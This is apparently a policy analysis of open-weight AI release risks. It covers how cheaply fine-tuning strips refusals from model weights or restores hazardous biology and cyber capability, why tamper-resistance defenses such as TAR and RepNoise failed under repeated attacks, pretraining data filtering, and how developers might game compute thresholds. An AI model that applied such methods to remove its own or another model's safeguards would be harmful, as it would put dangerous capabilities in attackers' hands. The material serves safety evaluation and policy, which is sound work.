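"Easy to fine-tune" can mean that it takes little effort to remove the safeguards the developer trained into the weights, mainly refusals of dangerous requests, so that the model answers questions it would otherwise refuse. It can also mean that it takes little effort to make the model's answers better, by adding a hazardous capability it lacks or restoring one the developer tried to remove.

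### Removing safeguards

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defenses against tampering. It graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and convincing answers. To exclude attacks that simply wrecked the model, it counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of these attacks. Larger size did not protect models in a few further trials, where one with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

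Removing safeguards by fine-tuning can also take little data, time or money. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports removing them from Llama 3 models with only 51 training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

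An indicator with almost the same value for every model can't help distinguish between them. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed releases, a rule that flagged every model with easily removed refusals would flag nearly all of them. It would catch the 10 hazardous models, but with a precision of about 1%.

To measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, Dombrowski and colleagues use a simple product:

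effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-domain questions × share of dangerous requests answered

Dombrowski and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the increase in this number when the safeguards are removed. Suppose two models each answer 5% of dangerous requests before tampering and 95% afterwards. If the first has 80% accuracy, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.76. If the second has 40% accuracy, its score rises from 0.02 to 0.38. The first model's gap is twice as large, although its safeguards were no easier to remove. The gap therefore depends mainly on capability, which probably explains why it grew with model size in both families they tested.

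### Adding or restoring a capability

The effort needed to add a capability varies much more than the effort needed to remove refusals from a model that can already produce the answer. How quickly a model learns a new skill depends on its existing capabilities and on the quality of the new training data. The same budget can also have very different effects in two fields, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

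This second kind of ease also matters more to a release decision. Testers can remove a model's refusals and measure what it can do, but a single test won't show how much more capable someone could make it with further fine-tuning.

A more useful measure is a curve that relates the score to the fine-tuning budget:

H(b) = the highest hazardous-domain score anyone can reach by spending up to b on fine-tuning

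Testers would start from a version that no longer refuses, so that H(0) measures the capability already in the weights. The definition uses the highest score because too much training can make a model worse, and an attacker can keep the best version. H therefore never falls as the budget grows.

Testers can measure the budget in examples, steps or dollars. A step is one adjustment of the weights. At 8 examples per step, 1,000 steps cover 8,000 examples, and at 64 they cover 64,000, so a step count means little without the number of examples per step. Dollars are easier to compare with an attacker's resources, but the total should include the cost of collecting data as well as computing. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

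Suppose two models both score 40% on a test of hazardous biology, and a regulator worries about scores of 60% or more.

| Fine-tuning budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 40% |
| $100 | 41% | 52% |
| $1,000 | 43% | 61% |
| $10,000 | 47% | 66% |
| $100,000 | 53% | 68% |
| $1,000,000 | 61% | 69% |

The two models would score equally on an ordinary capability test. But a student could afford to fine-tune Model B past 60%, while only a well-funded organization could afford to do the same with Model A. Testing only at the largest fine-tuning budget would also hide this difference, because both models end up above 60%.

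The curve also moves as training gets cheaper. If the cost of each result fell by two thirds every year, the million-dollar result for Model A would cost about $37,000 after three years. The curve should therefore include a date, and the release decision should leave some margin for falling costs.

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured roughly this kind of curve for 11 open models. They trained each model on hazardous material for 500 steps and tested it every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general questions, then used the area under the resulting curve as a measure of tamper resistance. The scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.358 and showed no apparent correlation with parameter count. For example, Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than both the 0.6B and 4B versions.

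The area is a poor basis for a release decision, however, because a model can score badly by being either dangerous or useless. The last-place model, which had a defense called TAR, got about 92% of the hazardous questions wrong, but its general accuracy averaged only 14%. It is a bad product, but it is probably less dangerous than most of the models ranked above it. Publishing the hazardous and general scores as separate curves is better. Small differences in the ranking also mean little with only 100 questions per test.

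### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the fullest pre-release study of this kind with gpt-oss on August 5, 2025. Developers had usually tested the version they planned to publish, with its refusals in place. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could and then tested the result. They call this "malicious fine-tuning".

The team imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. To simulate the attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than most attackers' methods.

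Refusals fell to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. The team then worked on biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, a third area in OpenAI's safety framework, because it considered the model too far from a dangerous level for extra training to matter.

For biology, the team trained the model on specialist problems and web browsing. They compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

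| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |

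On the written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. On four further tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

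Training the model on 264 security puzzles hardly improved its hacking skills. Its scores on harder, professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. It did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Its usual mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, were general ones that more security training didn't fix. Repeated attempts would have helped a little. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but that many attempts against a live system would be likely to attract notice.

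OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below "High". Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and this helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights.

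The comparison with open models was fairly cautious because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the other three models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison with the "High" level is less reassuring. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so a model close to o3 may not have been far below that threshold.

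The absolute scores may also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy and that they gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't add back the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. Anyone who kept the weights can now use better data and methods.

The study also provides little evidence about attackers with less money, because it mostly reports scores before and after an expensive training run. The team attributes most of the gain in biology to the missing refusals and the browser, so an attacker might have got much of it for far less than a million dollars.

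Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. That July, however, Thinking Machines included a worst-case fine-tuning study in its assessment of Inkling.

### What the 2024 defenses promised

If developers could make weights resist harmful training, the whole curve would be lower or flatter. Two proposals from 2024 seemed to show this was possible. The first, RepNoise, is meant to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

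The other is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It first suppresses a model's knowledge of a weapons-related subject, then trains the model against simulated attacks so that the knowledge is hard to restore. The published abstract describes safeguards that last through "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and the longest tests ran to 5,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues presented these results as evidence that progress was possible, but also reported that some kinds of fine-tuning overcame the safeguards.

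Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then repeated the original tests with the same models and software, but ran each attack five times with the training examples in a different random order. For RepNoise, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three settings they tried. For TAR, the original paper had reported that after two of three attacks, the model answered about 25% of biology questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. In the repeated tests, the model scored above 60% in the best run of each of the three attacks, close to its score before the defense.

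Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless material brought back much of the knowledge that the two methods were supposed to remove. Harmless material can't teach a model about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This affects the curve because recovering hidden knowledge takes much less training than teaching it from scratch.

The TAR paper averaged the scores from 28 attacks, which also made the defense look stronger, since an attacker needs only the best attack. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 65%, the average is about 28%, which looks like a success for the defense even though an attacker can reach 65%.

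### Later benchmarks

Larger comparisons have mostly confirmed these doubts. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. Four barely changed the average result of deliberate attacks on the two models that already followed instructions. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities without making them safe.

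Defenses did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a carefully adjusted defense called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two carefully adjusted defenses kept the score below 0.82. Such defenses may be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts, even though they wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

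Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defenses to four models and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most of these runs, harmfulness rose about as early as it did in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest setting, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

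A defense called VAA was a partial exception. It kept Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, at 0.069 or below throughout. But it lowered the model's general score even before the attack, to 0.425 from 0.664 for the ordinary version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and stopped after three passes through the data, so they can't say whether VAA would have held for longer.

Hossain et al. and Zloczower et al. mainly measured whether models went back to answering harmful requests. There is less evidence about keeping a model ignorant of a hazardous subject, but it is somewhat more encouraging. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* credits the biggest improvement to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which kept dangerous material out of the training data.

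### Why a claim of resistance is limited to the attempts made

Qi and colleagues compare these defenses to household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is much broader than the evidence for it unless it similarly lists the methods, budgets and numbers of attempts tested.

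A measured curve is therefore a lower limit on H(b). If testers reach 60% for $1,000, the true value at that budget is at least 60%, and someone with better data or a luckier run may do better.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from the way developers build the defenses. Each method prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for a short time. The developer has to set those limits before release, and an attacker can then train for longer than the developer assumed. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defense withstood only several hundred steps.

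*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone running a model privately can also tamper with it without training it, which is cheaper. A flat fine-tuning curve would not rule that out. The need for skilled labor is also becoming less of an obstacle. The essay on moving targets argues that once an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, resistance to tampering depends largely on how much the work costs.

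A steep curve is therefore good evidence of danger, but a flat one is only moderate evidence of safety. Testers can make a flat curve more convincing by repeating each attack, continuing well past the point where the defense was designed to hold, and running the same attacks on an undefended model. If the attacks fail on the undefended model too, they were probably too weak to test the defense.

### The value of easy adaptation

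Ease of fine-tuning is also much of the reason for publishing weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the purposes of the release, and the company argues that people who know a job should be able to shape the models they use for it. Safety researchers also need to alter models to study them.

A rule against models that are easy to fine-tune in general would therefore block the most useful releases. A better rule would be based only on the curve for the hazardous subject, and developers would try to keep that curve flat while leaving others steep. The defenses tested so far are not precise enough to do this. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors published scored about 18% on general knowledge questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary version.

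Even a precise defense would hinder some legitimate work where useful and harmful skills overlap. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for ordinary science or security work could make it more dangerous as a by-product. A vaccine laboratory may want a model that learns virology quickly, and a company testing its own network wants one that learns to find flaws. For such subjects, a developer could keep the weights private at first and let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines lists this as a possible stage before a full release. The developer could check who the customers were and what they trained the model to do, but the customers would have to hand over their data.

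## What was left out of the training data

Fine-tuning quickly removes a model's refusals because the knowledge behind them is still in the weights. A developer can try to avoid this by removing hazardous material from the data before training, a method called pretraining filtering. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge then has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which should take more work than training the model to stop refusing.

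Filtering the training data could matter to a release decision because it may leave the model with less knowledge that could be used to cause harm, which testers can measure. The developer's description of the filter might also help a reviewer predict how the model would respond to untried fine-tuning, but only if the reviewer can check that description.

### How a filter works

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues describe a typical filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which they published in August 2025. It has four steps:

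1. A language model extracts suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
3. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on labeled examples, reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it is hazardous.
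4. The program removes the documents whose probability is above a chosen threshold and keeps the rest.

The keyword search takes little compute but is crude. A document containing the word "virus", for example, may be about computer security. The classifier uses context, but running it on every document would take far more compute. The team combined the two, which kept filtering below 1% of the compute used for training.

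The threshold determines how much harmless text the developer discards to remove more of the hazardous text. Suppose 2,000 of a million documents are hazardous, and the keyword search flags 84,000 documents, including 1,900 of the hazardous ones.

| Filter setting | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything flagged | 1,900 | 100 | 82,100 |
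| Classifier with a low threshold | 1,805 | 195 | 8,210 |
| Classifier with a high threshold | 1,520 | 480 | 821 |

The harmless documents lost are mostly about related subjects, such as vaccines and food safety, so a strict filter reduces the model's usefulness most in medicine and biology. Even the strictest setting leaves in the 100 documents that the keyword search missed. In a collection of 300 million documents, the same error rate would leave 30,000, which is more than the team used to build its list of terms. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents can still leave plenty for a model to learn from, although they would be scattered among a vast amount of other text.

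### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data. For the second, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. For the third, they used the same strict filter in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96% of documents.

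The main test was WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of the multiple-choice test WMDP-Chem. The unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly. When the team hid the answer choices and measured which answer the model gave the highest probability, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They did somewhat better with the choices listed, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

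The filtered models also withstood far more fine-tuning than models with earlier defenses. After up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, their scores had risen but were still well below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, the main defense used for comparison, scrambles a model's internal signals when a hazardous subject comes up. It failed after less than a tenth as much training.

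In a further test, training on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the material, whereas circuit breaking had only hidden it.

However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked once the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

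The paper concedes that 10,000 steps is not much training, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. It suggests that collecting good data would be harder, and notes that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. That figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one attack of this length costs about $50 in computing. They treat such an attack as enough to reverse the filter, although the original models hadn't fully caught up by then. Even if a complete recovery took ten times as much training, it would cost only $500, so the protection depends almost entirely on how hard the data are to get.

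### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. On the weapons questions, the filter they chose lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

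(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, writing or code. But the unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that the experiment is weak evidence about what a filter would do to a leading model. The team didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, and listed that as future work.

The experiment also shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on a classifier's accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by Claude. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection,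 so the team tried adding it as a second check after the small model. This two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote.

Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering proved ineffective. They think the details of the method may matter a great deal, but they can't compare it closely with other cases because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

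### What the 2026 tests add

Filtering seems to suppress knowledge more strongly in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them, as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. The second method keeps more harmless text, because a news story with one medical paragraph doesn't lose its other paragraphs.

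The largest model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead had the same effect as using about one-thirtieth of the compute. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Filtering was less impressive at resisting fine-tuning. In the same experiments, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method applied after training, while undoing the finer filter took 13 times as many.

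Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that very little training undid the effect of even the finer filter. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a model with about 1 billion parameters had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 100,000 |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 230,000 |
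| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

The last row shows their own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. This made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, with little effect on general ability. But by the usual compute formula, a single H100 can train a model of this size on 2 million tokens in less than a minute.

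Training on 100,000 tokens could undo one filter, while 300 million couldn't fully undo another, probably partly because recovery was measured differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary well before it can answer medical questions. Rules based on the number of tokens needed to undo a filter would therefore have to specify the test as well as the amount of training.

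Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which are closer to a real hazard. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and developers usually publish the weights. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of biological models rely on filtering to prevent misuse. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations.

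Increasing the model's size improved its predictions for non-viral proteins equally with or without the filter. For viral proteins, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and fine-tuning slightly weakened the model on non-viral proteins.

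The filter's effect also varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss in ability to predict mutations was for retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A reviewer who saw only the average might conclude that the filter had worked against every virus on the list.

Filtering the training data also gives everyone the same model, including researchers who need the missing knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative, developed with AE Studio, that stores each hazardous subject in a separate part of the network. A developer could delete those parts before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked and resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. These tests measured how well the models predicted text.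 Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the Deep Ignorance models, and a larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

### Knowledge and skill

Filtering seems to work best when a harmful task requires specific facts from a limited body of text, as some tasks in biology do. It works poorly against general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* offers the plausible explanation that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. Casper and colleagues add that removing a whole field of science has produced more durable results than removing a narrow topic within it.

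Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills because it depends heavily on ordinary programming. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI attempted this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 24, 2026, with the weights due by November 4. The company removed cybersecurity material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

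The reduction is small for an attacker who can try again, since two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time. More importantly, the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it wants to avoid publishing weights that raise the absolute limit of cyber abilities, but a model can be less capable than the best closed models and still be more capable than any model people can already download.

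A capable model might also work out the missing facts. A commenter on a post by O'Brien (2026) asks whether a model that has never read about bombs could design one from its knowledge of physics and chemistry. The models in these experiments are probably too weak to do this, so the results don't rule out that a much better reasoner could. Removing enough basic science from the training data to prevent this would ruin the model for most scientific work.

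### Search tools and a change of mind

An attacker may not need to restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data if the model can look it up. Many people now use models as agents that search the web and read documents. Filtering therefore gives the least protection when the hazardous information is easy to find but hard to apply.

In 2025, the Deep Ignorance team argued that a model would add little in such cases, because a person with a search tool could read the same material. O'Brien now rejects that argument. He knows how to program, yet a group of AI agents still greatly speeds up his experiments, and he expects attackers to benefit similarly. He worries that the paper gave a "too rosy" picture and considers filtering alone insufficient for open weights.

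The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering training data as effective against some unwanted abilities and as a promising way to make open-weight models resist tampering, but notes that filtering has costs and makes errors. Thinking Machines was more cautious in July 2026, when it wrote that reducing specialized dangerous knowledge by selecting training data was still an "active research question".

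A model trained on filtered data should still have to pass the same tests before release as one trained on unfiltered data. There is good evidence that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject, but very little that it can stop a leading model with search tools and fine-tuning from helping someone who already has the relevant documents. Developers still have good reason to filter, since it costs little and makes casual misuse harder.

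### Checking a claim about missing data

No one can read from the weights which documents a developer used. A reviewer has three main ways to check a claim about filtering.

| Evidence | What the reviewer needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The developer's document | What the developer says it did | Usually too vague to check |
| Access to the data | The full training collection and records of its use | How much hazardous material remained | Expensive, and developers guard their data |
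| Tests for residual knowledge | The weights | What the model knows and how easily it learns more | A low score may have another cause |

Current public summaries give little information about what was left out. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) covers Inkling. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names the web archive Common Crawl as one source, and describes the text as "curated and filtered". The form has a heading for illegal content, under which the company reports "some filtering", but no heading for hazardous knowledge. A paper on the biology of a dangerous virus is usually legal, so removing illegal content would leave it in.

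A more useful summary would list the subjects and languages the filter covered, the share of documents it removed at each stage, and its error rates on real documents. Companies may resist giving that much detail. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, attributes companies' secrecy about pretraining to competition and fear of copyright claims.

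Giving an auditor confidential access would avoid some of those objections, but reading a sample isn't enough to rule out hazardous documents. If an auditor checks 3,000 random documents and finds none that are hazardous, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. A collection of 300 million documents could still contain almost 300,000 hazardous ones.

Running an independent filter over everything would be more reliable. The Deep Ignorance filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour. Filtering 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as many, might cost about $240,000 with the same method. The auditor would also have to examine fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks and text written by other models. Inkling's developer used third-party models to help produce synthetic data, and a model with unfiltered knowledge could reintroduce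 material that the filter had removed. The auditor would still need proof that these were the files the developer trained on.

Once the weights are available, testers can check for residual knowledge without the developer's cooperation. Before release, they need the developer to give them private access. They should first remove the model's refusals, then compare its score on the hazardous subject with its scores on neighboring ones, since a model that does poorly on all of them may simply be weak. Next, they can train it briefly on harmless text, as in Deep Ignorance. If its score on the hazardous subject jumps, the model probably had the knowledge all along, contrary to the claim that it never learned it. If the score doesn't move, the claim is more believable but still unproven.

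Developers could also provide direct evidence that their filter works by training two small models, one with the filter and one without. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed for computing, training a pair the size of the Deep Ignorance models would cost about $32,000. Independent testers could then measure how much hazardous knowledge the filter removed and how much fine-tuning it took to restore that knowledge. The full-size model might behave differently, so the testers would still have to test its weights. If those tests show that the model has the hazardous knowledge, or can regain it with little fine-tuning, how carefully the developer filtered the data doesn't matter for the release decision.

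## How developers can game the indicators

Few outsiders could tell if a developer falsely claimed to have filtered its training data. Developers can also manipulate the other indicators to some extent, and they have more reason to do so once a number determines whether a release brings extra duties or a delay.

### Three ways to get the same number

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. It may have found a better training method and not needed more compute. It may have planned a larger run and cut it short to avoid the extra duties. Or it may have used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and left some out of its report.

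A developer who cuts a training run short to stay under a compute threshold is gaming the indicator, though usually legally. Leaving compute out of the report is misreporting, and ordinary efficiency is neither. A regulator needs to know which of these happened to decide on a penalty, but all three raise a concern about hazard because a capable model may have avoided closer review.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This probably reflects ordinary efficiency, because the company has also proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a developer trying to stay under the 10²⁶ threshold would be unlikely to do.

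### When gaming pays

A developer gains from gaming a threshold if:

cost of the duty > cost of avoidance + probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

A developer under the duty faces testing, paperwork and delay. If its model is open-weight, it also faces the chance that the tests lead to a decision not to publish. A developer that avoids the duty gives something up, such as the performance it would have gained from more training.

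Suppose the required tests cost $2 million and delay a release by four weeks, at $1 million a week. The duty to test then costs the developer $6 million. These figures and the others below are invented.

| | Cost of avoidance | Expected penalty | Total | Cheaper than the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the run short | $1 million | None | $1 million | Yes |
| Misreporting, 5% chance of a $20 million fine | $0.1 million | $1 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
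| Misreporting, 40% chance of the same fine | $0.1 million | $8 million | $8.1 million | No |

More inspections would make misreporting a bad bet, but they wouldn't stop developers from cutting runs short, because that breaks no rule.

Ending a training run early to stay under a compute threshold harms the model's performance more the further above the threshold the developer had planned to go. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 10% less compute raises a model's prediction error by about 1.6%, which is less than the 2% change they treat as reliably detectable. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴, and its users might never notice. If it had planned to use 10²⁶, stopping there would raise the error by about 41%, so it would probably cross the threshold and accept the duties that follow.

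Penalties also do less good with open weights, because a fine doesn't recall them.

### How firms behave at other size limits

Economists have studied the same choice among ordinary businesses. In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to set up a health and safety committee and a works council, which represents the staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. Its explanation is much like the inequality above. A manager who would otherwise employ slightly more than 49 people loses little by stopping there, while one who could run a far larger firm would give up too much profit. The paper estimated that the regulations cost the equivalent of a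 2.3% tax on labor.

In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) suggest that the spike in companies with 49 employees comes from under-reporting. Studies that find the spike generally take the number of employees from tax returns, which employers fill in themselves. When the team recalculated it from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, the spike disappeared.

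Between 2002 and 2015, about 50% of firms below the 50-employee threshold reported fewer employees than they had, compared with about 70% at the threshold. Much of the mismatch must be ordinary error, since it was common even below the threshold. But ordinary error wouldn't become more common at exactly 50 employees. Leaving out one employee became more common at 50, leaving out two at 51, and so on, each time bringing the reported size down to 49.

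Misreporting carried little risk, because a wrong headcount on a tax return brought no tax penalty and inspectors had little reason to look at it. It also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% once the reported size passed 49.

American companies seem to have relied more on legal adjustments. Several disclosure and auditing rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found companies clustering just below limits of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies near a limit mainly replaced shares with debt, which lowered their float without changing their operations. The clusters appeared only while the rules were in force, and none appeared at arbitrary values,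 so the rules very likely caused them.

The effect may be small, though. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports only modest clustering of firms below the $75 million limit after 2002, and almost none from 2010 to 2015.

### Staying below a compute threshold

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to avoid a duty. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to do it, but their cases are all hypothetical and they name no developer.

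A lack of observed threshold avoidance is weak evidence of good behavior. At the end of 2024, there were no known models above 10²⁶ FLOP and only about 20 above 10²⁵, so few developers had much reason to avoid a threshold. Avoidance would also be hard to detect. The French and American studies used data on thousands of firms, while only dozens of AI models are near a threshold. An outside estimate with a threefold range could put a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP between about 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵, so these estimates would be too imprecise to reveal a cluster just below the EU threshold.

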